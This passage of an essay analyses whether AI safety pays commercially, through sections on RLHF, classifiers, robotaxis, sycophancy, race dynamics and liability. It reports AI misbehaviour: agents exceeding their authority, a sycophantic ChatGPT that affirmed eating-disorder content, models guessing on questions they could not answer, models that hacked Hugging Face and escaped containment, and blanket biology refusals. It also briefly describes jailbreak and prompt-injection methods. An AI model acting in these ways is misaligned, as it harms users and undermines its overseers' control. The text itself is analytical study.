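The model's most important limit is that it covers only routine errors, which become steadily less common as companies collect more safety data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes. Nobody has enough experience of them to know whether more data would reduce the risk in the same way, and the developer may have no means of charging for the work of preventing them. In Trout's example, a model escapes during testing, before it has any deployers, so there is no fee the developer could have raised to pay for preventing the escape.

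## AI safety that customers pay for, and where they do not

Customers notice routine errors and can switch to a competitor, so an AI company should be able to earn money by preventing them. The clearest success so far is a training method that made language models both safer and easier to sell.

Early models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so a user who asked for an explanation might get a list of similar requests instead. OpenAI largely fixed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked several answers to the same request, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI trained the language model to write answers that the second model scored highly.

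*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI tested on the kinds of requests its customers sent. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

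A model that small costs far less to run, so OpenAI could offer a better product at a lower cost. InstructGPT also gave more truthful answers, wrote less toxic text and kept more reliably to limits users set. Like the automatic coupler on the railways, the method improved safety and output together. But the method teaches a model to give answers people prefer, so it makes the model safer only when people prefer the safer answer.

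### Agents that stay within their instructions

Following instructions matters more once a model can delete files or send emails, because the customer's own property is at risk. OpenAI uses this as a selling point for GPT-6 Astra, a model launched in September 2026. The company's announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, calls it the best-aligned model OpenAI has made and says that customers can delegate work to it with more confidence. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their authority by giving them difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards it uses in its products. The older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

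A 0% test result doesn't mean the model will never overstep in real use. But OpenAI clearly expects buyers to care, and this kind of alignment research plausibly pays for itself.

Buyers also complain when a model gets worse at understanding them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He reports mostly negative feedback, based on his reading of people's reactions rather than a survey. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded at the launch that the company needed to do more to make its models "nice to work with", and promised to prioritise it.

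The same model beat earlier models on a different measure of alignment. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave it 37.6% for alignment on a set of professional tasks, still a low score but well above the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A hospital might be happier with it than a programmer would be.

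Some defects are harder for buyers to notice. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may obey them, for instance by sending the attacker the customer's files. Customers would suffer much of the loss, so they should be willing to pay for an agent that resists such attacks. But to test an agent's resistance, they would need skilled people to attack it, and even those people might miss a method that a criminal later finds. Banks employ such people, but most small firms don't and will probably have to trust the seller.

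### What large customers ask for

Business customers sometimes get a developer to change its safeguards. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began storing business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sophisticated attackers can spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so checking each conversation and then deleting it isn't enough. Some attackers also use credentials stolen from legitimate customers.

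Many customers struggled to use a model on these terms, especially in regulated industries, where the law may restrict who can see a client's documents. Anthropic therefore designed a system with more than 100 of these customers and announced it that September. The customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan the data for signs of hacking, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic needs to read the data.

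Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, so the return has to come from selling more access to its models. One customer said the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. The profit from such sales is the "extra profit" term in the formula for the benefit per dollar, and it can make a safeguard pay for itself even if the safeguard never prevents an accident.

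Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the companies consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, which is more persuasive because two competitors seem to have decided independently that they would lose business without one.

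These customers most wanted confidentiality, which protects them and their clients. They generally understood the value of monitoring, but Anthropic's monitoring, which also protects strangers from hackers and terrorists, made the model hard for them to use. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor with no stored data until the new system was ready, although it had just explained why effective detection requires storing data. The new system should work well when someone has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer is then a victim and will want to act on the warning. It offers less protection when the person misusing the model is also responsible for reading the warnings.

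Consultancies such as EY and McKinsey have tried to measure the commercial return on responsible AI more broadly by surveying executives about their losses from AI and the benefits of controlling it. These firms sell responsible AI advice, so they have an interest in finding large losses and good returns. Their surveys also have the same flaws as the interviews that produced the 2.2 return on workplace safety, since executives are again estimating losses that didn't happen.

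### What safeguards cost

The costs of some AI safeguards are much better documented than the returns. Anthropic has published figures for classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones, such as requests for help making chemical weapons. They mainly defend against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later version needs about 1% more computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

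The first version checked a user's request and the model's answer separately. Attackers could get past it, for example by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic found that a classifier reading the two together cut successful attacks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing.

Anthropic therefore added a check that runs first and needs much less computing. It looks for signs of danger in the calculations the model already does, and passes only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. Some false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they lead to a second look, not a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the full system needs 40 times less computing than the compute-intensive classifier alone.

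The system also seems harder to beat. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different dangerous requests.

The table below applies the two computing costs to an imaginary developer that spends $100 million a year on running its models. The last row shows how much harm the classifiers would have to prevent to break even if the developer bore a fifth of the loss, roughly the share employers bear for work injuries.

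| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Yearly cost of extra computing | $23.7 million | $1 million |
| Harm prevented per year needed to break even | $118.5 million | $5 million |

The fall in cost helps the business case as much as making the developer pay almost five times the loss instead of a fifth of it, which no court would order. Research that makes safeguards cheaper can therefore improve the business case more than liability can. But the table doesn't include the cost of that research or any sales lost when a model refuses a harmless request.

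Those lost sales can matter a lot when a developer is worried about what its model can do. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answered them instead.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average understates the effect on biologists. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93% to 56%, dropping it from second place to 94th.

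Customers usually lose less than this suggests, because they still get an answer from the weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also describes a test of AI agents in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and the weaker model passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The combined score was only slightly lower than Fable 5's own, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so a buyer comparing the two had one more reason to choose OpenAI.

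In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier, which cut diverted requests by about 85%. Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development, so Anthropic was giving up some sales of its best model to drug companies. But it says the alternative to a crude classifier was to hold back the model for weeks or months. If so, the safeguard more than paid for itself, because it let the company start selling to everyone else sooner.

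Government pressure, rather than customer demand, determined how strict some of these safeguards are. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch, having learned that researchers at Amazon had got around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic still added a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more routine programming. The suspension probably cost the company more than the classifier did.

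Anthropic has the top-rated model even with strict safeguards. It still diverts risky requests on Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Intelligence Index in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The index ranks models by their scores on a range of tests.

### Robotaxis

A driverless taxi has to be safe to be worth anything, so robotaxis should be a favourable case for the claim that AI safety pays. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities:

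| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, and the comparison isn't perfect. Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo estimated how many injury crashes were missing and added them to the human total. It also adjusted for its cars driving more in some parts of a city than in others. But Waymo has to report its crashes to the US government, and it publishes enough detail for other researchers to repeat the calculation.

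Independent evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, counted 64 crashes that it judged bad enough to need a police report, according to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The reinsurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for injuries and 88% fewer for property damage than with human drivers, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Claims are useful evidence because they reflect money that someone has to pay.

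It is less clear to what extent Waymo's passengers are paying for this safety. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. But Waymo also expanded its service over that time, and some passengers may simply like having no driver.

Many of the people Waymo protects aren't passengers. Of the 841 injury crashes it estimates it has avoided, 179 would have hurt pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and others would have hurt people in other cars. Waymo protects these strangers partly because it can't easily separate their safety from its passengers' safety. A sensor that detects an oncoming lorry protects the people in both vehicles. An AI developer, by contrast, can make a chatbot reliable for its users without making it harder for a criminal to misuse.

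A crash is also visible, and the company can't easily deny that its car was involved. Federal investigators opened a case when a Waymo hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, even though the car had braked to about 6 miles an hour and the child reported only minor injuries (The Verge Today).

By a rough calculation, the avoided crashes might save Waymo around $65 million a year, or more than $20,000 per car, which would pay for some expensive sensors. Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week with about 3,000 cars, and at its current rate it avoids about 12 injury crashes a week. The estimate assumes that each crash would have cost the company $100,000.

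Losing permission to operate could cost a company far more, as it did for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

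The crash data can't confirm that the safer company won. IIHS attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise and 89 to Waymo, but it didn't have Cruise's mileage and so couldn't calculate its crash rate. General Motors also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. A regulator, not customers, took Cruise's cars off the road. The robotaxi market rewards safety partly because companies need a permit and have to report their crashes. Developers of chatbots and coding agents face much weaker permit and reporting requirements.

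### When users prefer the less safe model

Customers can reward a safety measure only if they prefer the safer product. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

The release was an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which it provided.

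OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to train the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that using these ratings and making several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

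OpenAI's checks before the launch gave conflicting results. The update did well on standard tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Because none of the launch checks tested for flattery, OpenAI had to choose between the A/B results and the testers' impressions, and it went with the A/B results.

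OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own rules for its models had an entire section against this behaviour. OpenAI wasn't measuring whether its models followed that section.

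Users complained and the company withdrew the version within days, which could be a sign that the market works, but users' ratings had also helped cause the problem. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer and give it a thumbs-up, then dislike the product after seeing the same praise for everything. People noticed the flattery quickly because it was so blatant. A model only slightly more flattering than its predecessor would probably have passed the same checks and stayed in use.

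OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems like flattery even when A/B tests look good. That may mean giving up a version users would rate more highly, so the return would have to come from avoiding scandals and lawsuits. How much the company gives up also depends on how it makes money. Extra conversation uses computing power without adding revenue if users pay a flat fee, but it brings in money if the company sells advertising. The temptation to prolong conversations is probably greatest for companion services such as Character.AI, where conversation is the whole product.

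Training a model to please someone other than its users may not solve the problem. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

### Admitting ignorance

Buyers may also fail to reward a model for admitting what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis tests models with factual questions on many topics. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm still ranked the model second overall in its Intelligence Index.

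A ranking isn't a sales figure, and developers do work on this problem. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of such questions, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The November figure comes from a newer version of the test, so it doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have become worse.)

A low rate of guessing is also not enough to make a model useful. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model with very little knowledge can still be honest by declining to answer almost every question.

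Buyers therefore have to weigh knowledge against honesty. Two imaginary models answer the same 100 questions. When Model A lacks the answer, it guesses about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra does.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 16 | 45 |
| Rate of guessing | 60% | 10% |

Model A gives 10 more correct answers than Model B, but also 19 more wrong ones. A buyer should choose Model B if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 53% of the value of a correct one. A pharmacist checking a dose should therefore choose Model B, while a novelist looking for ideas should choose Model A because a wrong answer does them almost no harm.

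This reasoning assumes that the buyer bears the harm from mistakes. Suppose a clinic uses the model to answer patients' questions, and the patients bear four fifths of the harm from a wrong answer. The clinic would then prefer Model A unless the total harm from a wrong answer was more than 2.6 times the value of a correct answer to the clinic. Below that threshold, Model B's developer would lose the sale even if its model were much better for the patients.

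## Catastrophic risk, shared research and the cost of slowing down

Some AI safety measures mostly protect people who will never be customers of the company paying for the measures. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects potential victims anywhere in the world. Research on controlling models more powerful than today's has no customers yet. Delaying a model until it is safer protects the public but annoys customers who are waiting for it.

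Preventing catastrophes, publishing safety research and delaying releases can be worth far more to society than they cost and still lose money for the developer. A developer can't lose more than it is worth in a catastrophe, its rivals can copy the research it publishes, and its customers can go elsewhere while it delays a release.

### Losses larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm. Extra testing would cost $2 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%.

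| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss avoided per year | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly cost of testing | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Benefit per dollar | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The developer bears at most a tenth of the loss, even if the courts take everything it has. If the disaster did $100 trillion of harm instead, the testing would be worth ten times as much to society but no more to the developer. BP did not reach this limit, because it was worth more than the $65 billion that Deepwater Horizon cost it.

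The limit also affects which disasters a developer tries to prevent. Suppose it can afford to eliminate either a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster or a 0.2% chance of a $10 trillion one. The bigger disaster would cost society an expected $20 billion, twice as much as the smaller one. But the developer's own expected loss is $10 billion from the smaller disaster and only $2 billion from the bigger one, so it would choose to prevent the smaller one.

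Trout doubts that limited assets are the industry's main problem, at least for losses of up to about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each pay that much. In 2025, Trout thought a loss that size could bankrupt many AI startups, and possibly Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, so the concern about Anthropic is out of date. Trout also suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run their companies much as they do now even if each had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That may be right, but no developer could pay for more than a fraction of the harm from a disaster that cost trillions.

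### Research that rivals can copy

Safety research creates a spillover, a benefit to rivals that didn't pay for it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and its results would save each of five developers $60 million. The industry would get back $3 for every dollar spent, but a developer that paid for the project alone would get back only 60 cents, so each would rather wait for another to fund it.

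Trout expects this to discourage exploratory research most. Developers have good reason to refine methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, because doing so improves their own products. They have less reason to study how to use a model safely when it may be trying to deceive them, or whether an entirely different design would be safer. That work costs a lot before it produces anything, and the result may be an idea that anyone can use.

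In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research should get more or much more priority. They might say the same about many kinds of research, but fewer chose "much more" when the examples included biased AI decisions, which suggests that catastrophic risks worried them most.

A developer could keep its safety discoveries secret, but its rivals' models would then remain more dangerous than they need to be. Anthropic says it wants rivals to copy its work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. This spillover would discourage a company interested only in profit, but it is part of Anthropic's purpose, so Anthropic's research budget is poor evidence of what a company would spend for profit alone.

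### Losing the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure to cut corners in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and only the team that finishes first matters. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0, which makes a disaster certain if it wins, and 1, which makes its AI completely safe. Precautions slow the team down:

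speed = ability − precaution

A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Consider two teams that know each other's abilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ and its level of precaution s.

1. The follower can overtake by taking slightly less precaution than s − Δ. Its expected score is then about s − Δ, because its level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding a disaster.
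2. If the follower stays behind, its expected score is s(1 − e).
3. It therefore gains by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e.
4. The leader knows this, so it takes precautions only up to Δ/e.

Suppose full precautions would take a year and the leader is three months ahead, so that Δ is 0.25.

| How much the teams mind losing (e) | Leader's level of precaution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
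| 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

The model assumes that skipping precautions makes a disaster certain, which few people believe, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But it shows why a leader may cut corners even though it would suffer from a disaster too. In the model, halving how much the teams mind losing improves safety as much as doubling the leader's advantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams or better information about rivals' progress can make the race more dangerous.

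Real developers release a new model every few months, so one that falls behind can catch up. Trout argues that many still behave as if the race had a single winner, because their leaders believe that the first company to build human-level AI could decide humanity's future. A startup that falls behind may also lose the investors it needs, which is a more immediate threat than a disaster that may never happen.

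Even if no single firm wins the market, a delay can be expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. If all of that growth depended on new models, launching each of them six weeks late would leave revenue about 16% lower, a loss of around $2.6 billion in a quarter of that size. The true loss is probably smaller, because existing models can also win new customers.

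If half of that $2.6 billion would have been profit, a developer worth $1 trillion would break even only if the delay cut its chance of losing everything by 0.13 percentage points. For a society with $10 trillion at stake, a cut of 0.013 percentage points would justify the same cost. But if rivals carry on as before, one developer's delay may hardly reduce the total risk.

### What prevention would be worth to everyone

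The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates the social return by putting a value on people's lives. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per person. Jones's basic formula is:

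s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of national income to spend on reducing the risk, δ is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of the spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. Multiplying them gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of national income a year.

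Jones's full model gives larger numbers. Under its standard assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income, or 8.3% if the risk is halved. The average over many simulations with randomly chosen assumptions is above 8%. These figures exclude any value placed on future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though Jones acknowledges that this was not necessarily the right amount.

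The effectiveness of the spending is largely a guess. By default, Jones assumes that money could eliminate half of the risk, and that spending a year's national income would achieve half of that reduction. Nobody has measured either number. If η were a tenth as large, the basic formula would give 0.18% instead of 1.8%. Jones also finds that the best amount to spend is sometimes nothing, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

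Even the low estimates are large compared with AI companies' revenue. One percent of American national income is about $290 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $18 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). At that rate, spending all their revenue on safety would cover only about a quarter of the $290 billion.

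### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July, during what should have been an internal test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

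The pause covered reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI was preparing to release. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. Smaller runs then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month, so the pause did not prevent its next big launch.

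OpenAI paused training again after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Both pauses followed incidents that could have hurt OpenAI itself. Another attack on an outside company might have brought lawsuits or government restrictions, so pausing may have been worthwhile even for a company that cared only about profit. OpenAI was also under pressure to speed up. 刘 reports that the company's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that some investors were disappointed with its growth.

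Some online commenters suspected that the August pause was marketing, or cover for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell. A pause may also cost less than it appears to when a company is short of computing power. By September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of such a shortage, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

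One of OpenAI's continuing costs is easier to measure. The company estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes about 20% as much computing as running those models. Anthropic's later classifiers need only about 1% extra computing to check customers' conversations. The 20% isn't safety's share of OpenAI's whole computing budget, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its computing this way. Safety's share of staff and budgets is hard to define too, since much alignment work also improves the product.

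### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, it said it had postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) reports that the company will use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

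Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior people, from its core work on model capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

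Part of this spending protects Anthropic. Stolen weights would let a competitor use its most valuable product, so security has a private return that alignment research on future models may not have. The delay is harder to explain by self-interest. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

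Anthropic could also afford to wait. It raised another $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. A developer short of money might have been less careful, like the employers that Cohn and Wardlaw studied.

Some critics think six weeks is far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. No developer could slow down for that long by itself and expect to keep its customers.

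### The cost of refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US military shows that a company can lose a customer over a safety position. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

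Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that the dispute over its designation could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

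The dispute could also have won customers who admired the refusal or trusted the company more because of it. Anthropic's revenue is only weak evidence of this. In the second quarter, the first full quarter after Trump's order, Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to 刘. Customers evidently did not leave in large numbers, but many may have preferred Anthropic's models. A better test would compare sales to military contractors, which had the most reason to leave, with sales to companies that don't deal with the Pentagon.

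Anthropic told investors about other costs of safety. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus discusses the problems caused by storing Claude Fable 5 customers' data, and he lists them among the reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter. He also thinks Anthropic is understating to investors how much it would give up for safety.

Anthropic's shareholders have agreed to some of this in advance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders also holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot easily force a change of course. Anthropic can therefore pay for safety measures that lose money, which most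 companies cannot do.

What Anthropic must legally tell investors still differs from what the public might want to know. Its prospectus devotes 69,800 words to risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else.

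### Why developers ask for common limits

Both Altman and Amodei want their competitors to slow down too. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, and Amodei has asked Congress to slow the whole industry.

One explanation, from the race model, is that a developer may sincerely want to be more careful but would fall behind unless its rivals did the same. Anthropic's prospectus fits this explanation. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company tells investors that it won't slow frontier development by itself, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Its six-week delay was therefore more than it had led investors to expect, but still short enough for it to keep competing.

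A more cynical explanation is that large developers want rules that keep out smaller competitors. A rule that costs $50 million a year to comply with would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $100 million a year. A limit on progress could also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect.

Amodei's proposals don't fit the cynical explanation very well. They include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, which would restrict Anthropic's own plans. METR, an outside evaluator, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with AI's help (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). But Google DeepMind also credits self-improvement for recent progress, so the limit would slow at least one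 of Anthropic's strongest competitors too.

Developers probably both fear falling behind and prefer rules that suit them. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic could have lobbied for a law without slowing down. But a six-week delay may also be worthwhile for the credibility it brings in Congress.

### Could restraint pay for itself?

The best argument that restraint can be profitable is that it helps firms recruit. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

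This resembles the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and it may work better in AI than in factories. AI researchers can often see how careful their employer is and can easily find another job. Suppose a developer with 2,000 researchers would have to pay each of them $300,000 more a year if they thought it was reckless. Its reputation for safety would then save it $600 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of alignment research.

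Staff do put pressure on AI firms. Siddiqui links OpenAI's more cautious attitude in September to resignations and public warnings from former researchers, as well as to security incidents. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so rivals may overestimate how much a practice matters. Researchers who own shares in their employer also stand to gain if it moves faster.

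Developers also have reason to fear an accident that turns customers and governments against the whole industry. Trout calls this an AI Three Mile Island, after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. Suppose there are five developers, and such an accident at any one of them would cost each of the five $200 billion. Suppose also that one developer could spend $500 million to lower its chance of causing the accident by 0.2 percentage points. This would reduce expected losses by $400 million for that developer and by $1.6 billion for the other four combined. Each dollar spent would therefore save the industry $4, but save the developer that pays only $0.80.

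Fear of a shared disaster gives each developer some reason to be careful, but also a reason to rely on the others' caution. Trout thinks this problem is worse among business customers, who can't easily judge the risks of a particular AI system and may go by the whole industry's reputation. A careful developer could then lose business because of a rival's accident.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to ABC News. The rise is too large to attribute to the delay without better evidence, and other news may have caused it. But it does suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to do the company serious damage.

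Gains in trust and recruitment could plausibly cover the cost of better tests, more alignment research and perhaps a short delay, but they are much less likely to cover the cost of a delay of several years. A developer that paused for that long while others continued would lose most of its customers, and probably many of the researchers who had joined because it was careful.

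## Liability for AI harm

Strangers whom an AI system harms cannot switch to a competitor, but they may be able to sue. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, raises the firm's share of the loss. In the first worked example, a firm that bore only a fifth of the loss got back 40 cents per dollar. Suppose victims bear the other four fifths, and courts make the firm repay them in half of all accidents:

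firm's share = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6

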